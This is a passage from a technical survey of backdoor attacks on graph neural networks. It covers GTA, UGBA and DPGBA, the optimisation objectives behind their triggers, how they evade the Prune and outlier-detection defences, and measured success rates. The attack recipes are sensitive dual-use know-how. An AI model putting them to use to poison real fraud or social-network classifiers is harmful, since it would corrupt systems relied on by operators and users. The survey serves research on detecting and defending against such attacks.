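A defender can also try to find the trigger and remove it. SBA's trigger is a dense subgraph, so Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran an existing algorithm for finding dense subgraphs on the triggered graphs, and even gave it the correct trigger size. Real social networks have many dense groups of their own, and the algorithm found the trigger in 13% of Bitcoin graphs, 5% of Twitter graphs and 2% of COLLAB graphs. On Twitter, removing the subgraphs it found cut accuracy on untriggered graphs to 58% and left the ASR at 77%.

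The best-documented detector for graph classification looks at the model's reasons for its predictions. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) introduces seven metrics calculated from GNN explanations, the kind of output that GNNExplainer provides, and combines them to separate poisoned training graphs from clean ones. Its accuracy is given as an F1 score, which balances the share of flagged graphs that are truly poisoned against the share of poisoned graphs that the detector flags, with 1 as a perfect score. The best scores for each type of attack were:

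| Attack | Highest F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random subgraph triggers | 0.911 |
| Triggers on nodes of low importance | 0.897 |
| Clean-label random triggers | 0.884 |
| Transferable attack | 0.872 |
| Adaptively generated triggers | 0.859 |
| Motif-based triggers | 0.846 |

These are maxima, so typical performance will be lower. But the second row is evidence against the advice to hide triggers on unimportant nodes, since the detector caught these triggers almost as well as randomly placed ones. This is unsurprising, because a trigger that controls the prediction becomes important to the model wherever it sits. The list does not include semantic triggers or models with several triggers. Sun and Dai, who tested no defences, suggest that explanations might expose a model's excessive reliance on one type of node.

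For molecules, the defender can also check the chemistry. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) presents ChemGuard, which checks before training whether each molecule's structure is chemically valid and whether its graph matches its text representation. The paper also tests several general defences on poisoned molecules already in the training set. The edge-dropping defence RIGBD and the certified defence PGNNCert lowered the ASR more than a method that searches for outliers among the model's internal representations. Neither removed the backdoor planted by ChemBack, an attack on molecular graphs.

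## Backdoors in node classification

In node classification, the attacker attaches the trigger to one node of a large graph. The trigger can influence that node's prediction only through edges, because the model does not pool all the nodes into a single vector. If the edge between the trigger and the node disappears, the attack fails, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The best-known early method is GTA (graph trojaning attack), which trains a small network to design a separate trigger for every input. Yang and colleagues still used it in 2026 to test defences.

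### The attack step by step

The attacker first chooses which nodes to poison. Early attacks pick them at random. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) instead selects representative nodes, and only from the unlabelled part of the graph, so the attacker supplies missing labels and does not have to overwrite correct ones. Only about a tenth of the nodes in the paper's experiments have labels, so a small attack has more weight in training than its share of the graph suggests. On Cora, 10 poisoned nodes make up less than 0.4% of the graph but roughly 4% of the labels.

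Next, the attacker builds a trigger for each chosen node. A trigger consists of a few new nodes (at most three in the main experiments), their features, and any edges among them. The attacker can use the same trigger for every poisoned node or produce triggers with a trigger generator. The attacker then links the trigger to the poisoned node with a trigger edge and gives that node the target class's label. Dai and colleagues argue that false labels are easy to plant on a social network that tries to detect malicious users, because many of its labels come from users' reports.

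The victim then trains a model $f$ on the altered graph by minimising

$$\sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f(v),\, y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(f(a(v, g_v)),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $V_L$ the set of correctly labelled nodes, $V_P$ the set of poisoned nodes, $y_t$ the target class, and $a(v, g_v)$ node $v$ with its trigger $g_v$ attached. The poisoned nodes come from various classes and have little in common except their triggers, so the model can usually fit them most easily by treating the trigger as a sign of the target class.

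After training, the attacker attaches a trigger to a test node. This needs no further optimisation, and Dai and colleagues report that it takes an average of 0.0017 seconds per node. In *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that at this stage the attacker can only create accounts, edit their profiles and form connections, as an ordinary user can. In a payment network, this is enough for attackers to make their own accounts look legitimate, or to make someone else's account look fraudulent so that the operator freezes it.

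### One trigger node among four neighbours

Suppose that a model scores a node for the target class by averaging one number from each neighbour, and assigns the target class if the mean is above zero. A node has four clean neighbours that each contribute −1 and one trigger node that contributes +9. With and without the trigger, the mean is

$$\frac{4 \times (-1) + 9}{5} = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4 \times (-1)}{4} = -1$$

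Removing one edge changes the class, even though the four clean neighbours stay the same. The result depends on the node's degree. With $d$ clean neighbours, the mean is $(9-d)/(d+1)$, which is positive only if $d$ is below 9:

| Clean neighbours | Mean without the trigger | Mean with the trigger | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +4.00 | yes |
| 4 | −1 | +1.00 | yes |
| 8 | −1 | +0.11 | yes |
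| 9 | −1 | 0.00 | no |
| 20 | −1 | −0.52 | no |
| 99 | −1 | −0.90 | no |

The trigger raises the mean by $10/(d+1)$, so each extra neighbour weakens its effect. An attacker can compensate by giving the trigger node more extreme features or by linking more trigger nodes to the target node. Two trigger nodes contributing +9 each would outweigh up to 17 clean neighbours. Either change makes the trigger easier to spot.

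A GCN differs from this model in two ways. It includes the node's own features, which act like another clean neighbour. If they also contribute −1, the mean with the trigger falls from +1 to +0.67. A GCN also gives more weight to neighbours with few edges, so a trigger node with one or two edges counts for more than a well-connected clean neighbour.

Training accounts for part of the trigger's large contribution. Training on the false label of a poisoned node with five neighbours increases the contributions of all five, including the clean ones. Training on correctly labelled nodes with similar clean neighbours lowers the clean neighbours' contributions again, but the trigger's contribution stays high because no clean node has the trigger as a neighbour. If the poisoned node has 99 clean neighbours, almost all of the increase goes to ordinary features. Dai and colleagues warn that false labels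 on high-degree nodes can noticeably reduce accuracy because the damage spreads to their neighbours.

### Effects on neighbouring nodes

In node classification, all the inputs share one graph, so a trigger can affect nodes that the attacker did not choose. This differs from classifying molecules as separate graphs, where a trigger in one molecule cannot change a model's prediction for another.

Suppose the toy node's network has a second layer that averages the neighbours' first-layer values. The trigger has changed the toy node's value from −1 to +1. If one of its neighbours has five neighbours, including the toy node, that neighbour now averages four values of −1 and one of +1, so its score rises from −1 to −0.6, which is not enough to change its class. But if three of the five carry triggers, its score becomes +0.2, and the model assigns it to the target class even though it has no trigger.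 Chen and colleagues found that attaching triggers to many test nodes at once raised the attack success rate (ASR) in some experiments and lowered it in others, which complicates measurement.

The original version of GTA for node classification deliberately uses this spread. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) replace a small subgraph with a trigger and try to make the GNN assign every unlabelled node within $K$ steps of it to the target class. $K$ is the number of layers in the GNN, so the trigger cannot influence nodes farther away. As they enlarged the trigger from 3 to 15 nodes, the ASR rose at first and then fell slightly. They attribute this to a larger trigger having more influence but also many more nodes within its range to convert.

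### GTA's original threat model

Most attacks on node classification now poison the victim's training data, but GTA began as model poisoning, in which the attacker hands over a model that already contains the backdoor. Liu and Li (2025) contrast the two approaches in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*.

In Xi and colleagues' scenario, the attacker takes a pre-trained GNN, changes its weights but not its architecture, and publishes it. A user downloads it, adds a classifier, and fine-tunes the system for their own task, such as identifying toxic chemicals. The attacker has a small sample, often 1%, of the data from that task, but does not know which classifier the user will add or how the user will fine-tune the system.

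GTA therefore works with embeddings, the vectors that the GNN passes to the classifier. If triggered graphs have almost the same embeddings as graphs of the target class, most simple classifiers will put them in that class. With a GNN pre-trained on the ChEMBL collection of molecules and transferred to toxicity data, GTA had an ASR between 90.1% and 99.5% on three quite different classifiers.

For node classification, however, Xi and colleagues assume the attacker has the whole graph and the classifier, so their results do not show that GTA works against unknown classifiers in this setting.

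### The trigger generator

GTA's trigger generator takes the subgraph that the trigger will replace and produces new edges and features for its nodes. An attention network first computes an encoding $z_i$ for each node $i$. The encoding combines the node's features with those of its neighbours, weighted by their estimated importance. The generator then calculates

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(W_c z_i,\, W_c z_j) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

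The first formula joins two trigger nodes if their encodings are similar enough after multiplication by the matrix $W_c$. The second gives each trigger node its features. Training adjusts $W_c$, $W_f$ and $b_f$, which Xi and colleagues collectively call $\omega$. These parameters are the same for all inputs, but the triggers differ because the encodings do.

In graph classification, GTA also has to find a place for the trigger. It replaces the subgraph that needs the fewest edge additions and deletions to match the trigger. Because the trigger and the best subgraph depend on each other, GTA starts with a random subgraph and alternates between updating the trigger and the subgraph, for up to three rounds by default. In node classification, the attacker picks the subgraph instead.

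### Bilevel optimisation

Changing the triggers changes the best weights for the model, and changing the weights changes the best triggers. Xi and colleagues write this as a bilevel problem, as Metattack does for ordinary poisoning:

$$\min_{\omega} \; \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*, \omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, \omega)$$

The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ measures the distance between the embeddings of triggered graphs and those of clean graphs in the target class. The retention loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ measures how far the altered GNN's embeddings of clean graphs have moved from the original GNN's. For node classification, both losses compare class predictions instead of embeddings.

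Solving the inner problem again after every small change to $\omega$ would take too long, so GTA alternates between updating the weights $\theta$ and updating the generator. It updates $\theta$ by gradient descent on the retention loss while the generator stays fixed. It then estimates what the weights would be after another such update and adjusts the generator to lower the attack loss at those estimated weights. Small errors build up over many rounds, so GTA periodically trains the model in full, for example every 20 iterations.

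The published formulas train the GNN's weights only on the retention loss. For graph classification, this loss contains only clean graphs, and the original weights already minimise it. For node classification, it covers only nodes more than $K$ steps from the trigger, which the trigger cannot influence. The algorithm as written therefore never trains the GNN to respond to triggers. It trains a generator against a nearly unchanged model, which is closer to an evasion attack than to a backdoor. Xi and colleagues describe the attack loss as shaping the GNN's embeddings, so their code may also train the weights on it.

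The data-poisoning version that Dai and colleagues use has no such gap. A two-layer GCN serves as the surrogate model. Apart from a similarity term in their own attack, UGBA, the problem is

$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{v \in V} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(a(v, g_v)),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(v),\, y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(a(v, g_v)),\, y_t\big) \right]$$

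The inner problem is the victim's training problem, with the poisoned nodes included. The outer problem covers every node in the graph, because the triggers must also work on test nodes that the attacker has not poisoned. The attacker trains the surrogate for five steps, updates the generator once, and repeats. The generator's update treats the surrogate's weights as constants, which takes much less computation than differentiating through 100 training steps, as Metattack does. The generator rounds its edge values to 0 or 1 when it builds a trigger but uses the unrounded values to calculate gradients.

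Training GTA in this way for 200 epochs took 37.7 seconds on OGB-arxiv with one graphics card. *HeteroHBA* (2025), an attack on graphs with several types of node, still uses this scheme, alternating between training a surrogate and training a generator. It attaches triggers to more nodes in the outer problem than in the inner one.

### Gains over fixed triggers

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two attacks that use the same trigger for every input. In the simpler one, all the trigger nodes have edges to one another and share a single optimised feature vector. The other optimises the trigger's edges and each trigger node's features separately. The node-classification tests used two graphs: Bitcoin, with 5,664 transactions labelled legitimate or illicit, and Facebook, with 12,539 pages in four categories. The graph-classification tests used molecules, and the arrows lead from the pre-training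 data to the user's task. The table gives the ASRs:

| Task | Fixed trigger, shared features | Fixed trigger, fully optimised | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin (nodes) | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% |
| Facebook (nodes) | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% |
| Toxicant → AIDS (graphs) | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| AIDS → Toxicant (graphs) | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| ChEMBL → Toxicant (graphs) | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% |

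In the node tests, GTA lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points on Bitcoin and 2.4 on Facebook, no more than the fixed triggers did. Its ASR exceeded the better fixed trigger's by 21.1 points on Bitcoin and 9.5 on Facebook, compared with 2.5 to 14.3 on molecules. Xi and colleagues suggest that adapting to local structure helps more in large, varied graphs. The fixed triggers also left less room for improvement on molecules. All the node ASRs may be somewhat inflated, because the definition does not exclude nodes already in the target class, which makes up 27% of the Bitcoin graph.

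Dai and colleagues compared GTA with random triggers by adapting SBA, the random-subgraph attack, to node classification. SBA-Samp copies the features of random real nodes. SBA-Gen draws features from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the real ones. With three-node triggers and a GraphSAGE model on OGB-arxiv, the ASRs were:

| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
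| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

GTA needed about a tenth as many poisoned nodes as SBA-Samp for a similar effect. It reached an ASR of 62.4% with 240 nodes, while SBA-Samp reached 75.5% with 2,400. The same paper also reports 61.0% for SBA-Samp and 70.8% for SBA-Gen with 2,400 nodes under what should be identical settings, so the exact gap is uncertain, but GTA clearly needed fewer nodes. The difference was larger on Flickr, where, with 80 poisoned nodes and a GCN, GTA had an ASR of 99.9% and both versions of SBA had 0%.

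### Why tailored triggers succeed more often

A random trigger initially has no particular connection to the target class, so the model must learn the connection entirely from the poisoned nodes. With 80 of them on OGB-arxiv, it learned almost nothing. GTA's generator searches for features that the surrogate model already associates with the target class, or can easily learn to, so the victim model needs fewer poisoned nodes.

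An attacker can also optimise a single trigger for all nodes. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) describes one way to do this with binary features. The attacker connects an all-zero trigger to each training node, calculates the gradient of the attack loss with respect to each trigger feature, and switches on the features with the largest gradients. The comparison between GTA and SBA therefore mixes the benefits of optimisation and tailoring. The gap between GTA and Xi and colleagues' fully optimised fixed trigger is a better estimate of what tailoring adds.

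Tailoring the trigger to each node would add little in the toy example. The features' contributions add up, so the same features work best for every node and only the necessary strength varies. Real models, however, have non-linear layers and often many classes. With many classes, the score a trigger has to beat depends on the paper's own class, such as databases or robotics.

Tailoring a trigger to a node can also help when the model uses attention. A graph attention network (GAT) calculates each neighbour's weight from the features of both nodes, so a trigger that suits a particular node can gain more weight. This may partly explain why tailoring helped more on Bitcoin, where the model was a GAT, than on Facebook, where it was GraphSAGE. Xi and colleagues explain the generally lower ASRs on Facebook differently, saying that its features are all 0 or 1, which makes changes to them less effective.

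Tailored triggers are also harder to find by looking for a common pattern. Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers that searches for the smallest change that moves every input into a given class. In their test on one set of molecules, the size of this change differed markedly between the target class and the other class when the trigger was fixed. With GTA, the sizes were similar to those in a clean model, because GTA tailors the trigger to each graph.

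### Conditions that weaken tailored triggers

A trigger that works on the surrogate model may work less well on the victim model. With a GCN surrogate and 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, GTA had an ASR of 94.3% against a GAT, 75.2% against a GCN and 55.5% against GraphSAGE. On Cora, its average ASR was 98.9% against a GCN but 72.3% against a GAT, where the spread was ±27.7 points over five runs.

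The training method matters even more than the architecture. Liu and Li used a GCN trained on labels to design GTA's triggers for PubMed. The ASR was about 88% against a GCN and a GAT trained in the same way. It fell to 31.5% against GRACE, which learns node representations without labels by comparing altered copies of the graph, and to 21.3% against GraphPrompt, which adapts a pre-trained model with a small learned prompt. Liu and Li attribute the drop to differences in how these models represent features. But the attacked GraphPrompt model classified only 37.7% of clean nodes correctly in a three-class problem, so some of its resistance may be due to poor classification.

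Liu and Li also argue that generators rely too heavily on the features of individual nodes. Their attack uses a small shared set of triggers taken from real parts of the graph around target-class nodes. It optimises the set and gives each poisoned node the trigger most similar to it. This is a compromise between using one fixed trigger and generating a new one for every node.

Tailored triggers can become less effective if the graph changes after the attacker designs them. Chen and colleagues simulated such changes on heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of nodes or edges, by adding noise to the features of test nodes and their neighbours. Most tailored triggers lost a large part of their ASR, while the two SBA variants usually lost only a little. DPGBA, which is also tailored, kept a high ASR but damaged clean accuracy. In a social network where users often edit their profiles,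 an attacker may do better with a fixed trigger if there are enough poisoned nodes to plant it.

### Features unlike those of real nodes

GTA's attack loss is low for any trigger that moves an input into the target class, and it has no penalty for trigger features that differ from those of real nodes. Gradient descent therefore keeps strengthening whichever features raise the target-class score, even if no real node has them. In the toy example, four ordinary neighbours contribute −1 each, so the trigger has to contribute more than +4 to outweigh them. If real nodes never contribute that much, a successful trigger has to differ from them.

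A trigger can stand out by differing from the node it is attached to or from real nodes in general. Dai and colleagues measured the first kind of difference on OGB-arxiv with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two feature vectors regardless of length. Nodes joined by GTA's trigger edges were much less similar than those joined by clean edges. Removing the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes cut GTA's ASR from 94.8% to 1.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 64.5%.

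SBA-Samp copies features from real nodes, but pruning still cut its ASR from 61.0% to 8.9%. The features are realistic, but they come from random nodes unrelated to the node under attack. Even a trigger that matches its node can be an outlier in the graph as a whole. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which introduced DPGBA, found that existing attacks either had a low ASR or produced outliers of this kind.

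Pruning did not reduce the ASR to zero on the smaller graphs. When Dai and colleagues also discarded the labels of nodes at the ends of the pruned edges, GTA and both versions of SBA still had an ASR of about 22% on PubMed and between 16% and 18% on Cora. Three different attacks would be unlikely to have such similar rates by chance, so most of the remaining successes are probably test nodes that belonged to the target class from the start.

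## Triggers made to resemble normal nodes

Defences can detect triggers that differ from the node they are attached to or from the graph as a whole. Prune, from Dai and colleagues, cuts edges between dissimilar nodes. The same paper presents UGBA, an attack that evades Prune by giving triggers features similar to those of the node they join. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* introduces OD (outlier detection), which deletes nodes that don't fit the graph's usual patterns, and DPGBA, an attack that evades OD by giving triggers features typical of the graph.

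### How Prune and OD work

Prune is the edge-cutting test described in the previous section. To remove about 10% of edges, Dai and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at roughly 0.1 on Cora and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. The cut-offs differ because Cora's features record individual words, and two papers on the same topic may share few words. OGB-arxiv's features are averages of word embeddings, and such averages tend to be similar.

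Prune, which cuts a tenth of the edges, can lower accuracy even when there is no attack. On clean graphs, it lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 79.7% on Cora and from 65.5% to 62.2% on OGB-arxiv, but did not lower it on PubMed.

OD trains an autoencoder called DOMINANT on the poisoned graph. The autoencoder compresses each node's features and connections into a short vector, then reconstructs them from it. The vector can capture only patterns that recur across the graph, so the autoencoder reconstructs unusual nodes badly. The defender deletes the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors and trains the classifier on the rest. On Cora, that is about 65 nodes, roughly twice the 30 trigger nodes in an attack with ten poisoned nodes. If an attacker plants more trigger nodes than the defender deletes, some will remain in the training graph.

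At test time, the defender reuses the same autoencoder and error threshold. Reusing the threshold matters because half of the test nodes now carry triggers, and deleting only the 3% of nodes with the highest error would leave most triggers in place. OD hardly affects clean accuracy, which fell from 83.9% to 83.8% on Cora.

SBA-Samp, the random trigger that copies features from real nodes, passes the OD check but fails the Prune check, while GTA's triggers fail both. On Cora, OD lowered SBA-Samp's attack success rate (ASR) from 35.2% to 34.7%, and in a separate experiment Prune lowered it from 34.9% to 16.7%.

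### UGBA: similarity to the node under attack

UGBA first decides which nodes to poison. If a trigger can win over the most typical nodes of each class, Dai and colleagues reason, it should work on most others too. They train a GCN on the available labels and use it to turn every unlabelled node into a vector $h_v$ that reflects both its features and its surroundings. For each predicted class except the target class, they group these vectors with k-means clustering and score each node by

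$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - c_v \rVert + \mu \cdot \deg(v)$$

where $c_v$ is the centre of the node's cluster, $\deg(v)$ is its degree, and $\mu$ sets how much the degree counts. A small distance means that the node is typical. The degree term steers the attacker away from well-connected nodes, whose false labels would damage accuracy around them. The published text tells the attacker to take the nodes with the highest scores, but that would select atypical, well-connected nodes, so it must mean the lowest.

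The attacker takes the same number of nodes from every cluster. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora and six classes to cover, the attacker takes one or two per class.

The trigger generator is a small network that reads the features of the node under attack and produces the trigger's features and edges. Its objective adds a similarity penalty to the bilevel problem that the data-poisoning version of GTA solves:

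$$\min_{\omega} \; \sum_{v \in V} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(a(v, g_v)),\, y_t\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{v \in V} \; \sum_{(j,k) \in E_v} \max\big(0,\; T - \cos(x_j, x_k)\big)$$

The first sum and its symbols are the same as for GTA. In the second, $E_v$ contains the trigger edge and any edges inside the trigger, and $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the features of the nodes they join. An edge adds to the penalty only if the similarity between these features is below the threshold $T$. Once every edge reaches $T$, more similarity doesn't reduce the penalty further, and the generator is trained only to improve the attack.

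The attacker must set $T$ at least as high as the defender's cut-off. UGBA sets $T$ to 0.5 on Cora, PubMed and Flickr and to 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. With those settings, its ASR, averaged over three types of GNN, stayed above 90% under Prune on all four graphs.

On Cora, the ASR even rose under Prune, from 96.95% to 98.89%. One likely reason is that Prune cuts some of a node's clean edges but keeps the trigger edge, so fewer clean neighbours counteract the trigger.

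Choosing which nodes to poison also seems to help. With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv and no defence, UGBA had an ASR of 96.59%, compared with 75.01% for GTA, which picks nodes at random. The similarity penalty can only restrict the generator, so it cannot explain UGBA's higher ASR. When Dai and colleagues replaced the selection step with random choice, the ASR fell and varied more between runs. UGBA lowered clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv from 65.5% to 64.1%, while GTA left it unchanged.

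UGBA is effective with a trigger of only two nodes. On OGB-arxiv, its attack success rate was 98.9% with two trigger nodes and 83.0% with one. When the defender used Prune and also discarded the labels of nodes on the cut edges, the rate was 94.0% with two nodes and 65.2% with one.

Dai and colleagues show that UGBA's trigger edges have similarities like those of clean edges, but they show this only for OGB-arxiv. On other graphs, the trigger edges may stand out. On Cora, where a cut-off of 0.1 removes a tenth of the edges, a similarity of 0.5 or more could be unusually high. A defender might then look for edges between unusually similar nodes, which Prune does not do.

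### The length of the feature vector

Because cosine similarity ignores the lengths of feature vectors, UGBA can strengthen its triggers in a way that Prune cannot detect.

Suppose the toy model from the previous section averages the first feature of a node's neighbours. The node under attack and its four clean neighbours all have features $(-1, 3)$. A trigger node with features $(1, 3)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to them, but the mean is $(-4 + 1)/5 = -0.6$, so the attack fails. Multiplying the trigger's features by nine, to $(9, 27)$, keeps the similarity at 0.8 and raises the mean to $+1$, so the attack succeeds. However, the trigger's feature vector is now about nine times as long as any real node's.

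*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* reduced PubMed's features to two dimensions, plotted them, and found that the triggers of both GTA and UGBA lay far from the real nodes. Outlier detection cut the success rate of both attacks to zero on all four graphs and all three types of GNN tested.

### DPGBA: similarity to the graph as a whole

DPGBA (distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack) trains its generator against an opponent. The opponent is a discriminator $d$, a two-layer GCN that estimates the probability that a node is real. The discriminator learns to tell real nodes from triggers while the generator learns to fool it, as in a generative adversarial network. The full objective is

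$$\min_{\omega} \max_{\phi} \; L_T + \lambda_1 L_D + \lambda_2 L_E$$

where $\phi$ stands for the discriminator's parameters. The surrogate model trains on the poisoned graph as in UGBA. The two weights set the balance between realism ($L_D$) and strength ($L_E$).

The realism term is

$$L_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log d(v) + \sum_{g} \log\big(1 - d(g)\big)$$

The discriminator raises this sum by assigning probabilities near one to real nodes and near zero to triggers $g$. The generator can lower it only by making triggers that the discriminator classifies as real nodes. Unlike cosine similarity, the discriminator can use the length of a feature vector, so it can detect triggers with enlarged features.

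The set $V_s$ leaves out real nodes that are unusual. Every benchmark graph has some outliers, and if the discriminator learned to accept them, the generator could imitate them. DPGBA therefore runs DOMINANT on the clean graph and keeps only nodes whose reconstruction error is not much above the mean.

Making triggers realistic weakens the attack, because a model learns to associate an extreme feature with the target class more easily than an ordinary one. In the toy example, a trigger of normal length contributes only $+1$, and two clean neighbours outweigh it. The attack then depends on the model learning to give extra weight to some combination of ordinary-looking features, which the other two terms encourage.

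The first is the usual attack loss with a weight for each node:

$$L_T = \sum_{v \in V_U} e^{-p_v} \, \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(a(v, g_v)),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes, and $p_v$ is the probability of the target class that the surrogate gives node $v$ with its trigger attached. The weight falls from 1 when $p_v = 0$ to about 0.37 when $p_v = 1$, so the generator's training puts more emphasis on nodes for which the trigger is not yet effective.

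The second works on the surrogate model's embeddings:

$$L_E = -\sum_{u, v \in V_U} S(\tilde{z}_u, \tilde{z}_v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in V_U} \sum_{c \in V_t} \log \frac{S(\tilde{z}_v, z_c)}{S(\tilde{z}_v, z_c) + \sum_{k} S(\tilde{z}_v, z_k)}$$

$S$ is cosine similarity, $\tilde{z}_v$ is the embedding of node $v$ with its trigger, $V_t$ contains the labelled nodes of the target class, and $k$ runs over labelled nodes of other classes. The first half of the formula pulls triggered nodes towards one another. Since these nodes start with quite different features, they can become alike only if the trigger dominates. The second half pulls them towards labelled nodes of the target class and away from those of other classes. As printed, the formula is undefined when the fraction is zero or negative, which can happen because cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Standard losses of this type avoid this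 by using exponentials, and the code may do the same.

DPGBA's ASR under OD, averaged over the three types of GNN, was 93.9% on Cora, 91.8% on PubMed and 94.8% on Flickr, at most 2.8 points lower than with no defence. OD removed nearly all the triggers when the realism term was left out. Leaving out $L_E$ lowered the ASR, but the triggers still got past OD.

DPGBA uses DOMINANT to choose $V_s$, but its success does not appear to depend on that detector. With five other outlier detectors for graphs, the ASR never fell below 90.9%. Training took 60.6 seconds on OGB-arxiv, compared with 41.8 for UGBA, so making the triggers more realistic adds little training time for the attacker.

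### Prune and OD against three attacks

Zhang and colleagues put the three attacks and two defences side by side. These are their ASRs for Cora:

| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.98% | 98.76% | 97.72% |
| Prune | 17.63% | 98.89% | 91.82% |
| OD | 0.04% | 0.03% | 94.33% |

GTA enforces neither kind of similarity, and either defence stops it. UGBA gets past Prune but not OD, and DPGBA gets past both. The other graphs show the same pattern. On OGB-arxiv, for example, the ASRs of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA were 0.01%, 93.07% and 90.47% with Prune, and 0.01%, 0.01% and 93.30% with OD. A defender who knew the attack was GTA or UGBA could choose a suitable filter, but defenders rarely know which attack was used.

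The table is weaker independent confirmation than it seems. Its Prune figures for GTA and UGBA, including the clean accuracies, match those of Dai and colleagues to two decimal places. Dai and colleagues averaged over three types of GNN with ten poisoned nodes, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe a GCN and 40 poisoned nodes, so the latter probably reused the older results. The three papers also share several authors. The gaps in the table are so wide that a different set-up is unlikely to reverse them, but Yang and colleagues later got much weaker protection from OD when they applied both defences only during training.

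The DPGBA figure under Prune also needs a qualification. DPGBA's objective doesn't require a trigger to resemble the particular node it joins. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* added UGBA's similarity penalty when testing DPGBA against Prune, and the result on Cora was 91.8%. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 91.82% is almost identical, so it probably describes the combined attack. It shows that one trigger can satisfy both notions of normal at once, but not that DPGBA passes Prune without the added penalty.

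The gap between 17.63% and 0.04% for GTA doesn't show that OD is the better defence against it. As with the similar rates in the previous section, most of the 17.63% are probably nodes that already belonged to the target class. OD's near-zero ASR suggests that the researchers counted an attack as failed whenever OD deleted its trigger, whatever the model then predicted.

### Realistic triggers against a clean model

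Removing every trigger from the training data does not make a model safe from DPGBA. Zhang and colleagues trained the clean GCN mentioned earlier on the poisoned graph after deleting every trigger. It still assigned 34.72% of nodes with DPGBA triggers to the target class on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, both more than twice the rate expected from random guessing.

Suppose the target class is "databases" and an attacker links a robotics paper with few citations to a fake paper that resembles typical database papers. A GCN trained on clean data has learned that papers mostly cite others on the same topic, so its prediction shifts towards databases. This part of the attack is ordinary evasion, because it misleads the model through its input and doesn't need poisoned training data.

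DPGBA's objective favours such triggers. The second half of $L_E$ rewards triggers that make a node's embedding resemble those of real target-class nodes, and a clean model may well produce similar embeddings. The remaining terms help the attacker exploit whatever the victim learns from the poisoned nodes.

The attacks that Dai and colleagues disabled with Prune and label removal are a better baseline than random guessing for measuring how much of the ASR comes from evasion, because classes differ in size and a trained model's predictions are not random. The ASRs of those disabled attacks settled at about 17% on Cora and below 0.2% on OGB-arxiv. DPGBA's triggers exceed this baseline by about 18 percentage points on a clean Cora model and 5 on a clean OGB-arxiv model.

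A backdoored model reached 97.72% and 95.63% on the same graphs. By this rough estimate, ordinary evasion accounts for about a fifth of the attack's effect on Cora and a twentieth on OGB-arxiv, with the backdoor accounting for the rest. The difference may arise because Cora's graph is sparser, so a trigger there has fewer neighbours to outweigh.

Zhang and colleagues did not test GTA or UGBA triggers on a clean model, so the experiment cannot show that a trigger must be realistic to fool one. An extreme trigger might fool a clean model more often, since it can push harder in the same direction. But a defender can use outlier detection (OD) at test time to filter out extreme triggers, while DPGBA's triggers pass.

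Attacks built purely for evasion can do considerably better than 5.4%. Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA, which add nodes to the graph only at test time. Against a GCN protected by Prune on OGB-arxiv, both succeeded about 66% of the time, compared with 94% for UGBA. The 66% figure may overstate the effect of the evasion attacks. If any wrong answer was counted as a success, more than a third of nodes would qualify without an attack, because that model classifies only about 62% of clean nodes correctly.

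Even after a defender deletes every poisoned node, the ASR on Cora is 34.72%, and real detectors miss some poisoned nodes. Yang and colleagues deleted the nodes their own detector found, retrained the model, and still measured an average ASR of 66.07% across several attacks and graphs.

To block the evasion part of the attack, a defense must also deal with triggers in the test graph. Zhang and colleagues considered training a separate detector to remove these triggers before classification, but decided against it. A trigger can consist of several nodes that look harmless individually, so the detector would have to judge them together, and the defender would have to run it on every new graph.

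## Feature triggers and poisoning with correct labels

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all attach new nodes to a poisoned node and give it the label of the target class. An attacker can drop either step. A feature trigger changes some of the node's own features and needs no new edge. A clean-label attack poisons only nodes that already belong to the target class, so every training label stays correct. The two choices are independent, and published attacks exist for all four combinations:

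| Trigger | Attacker relabels the poisoned nodes | Poisoned nodes keep their correct labels |
|---|---|---|
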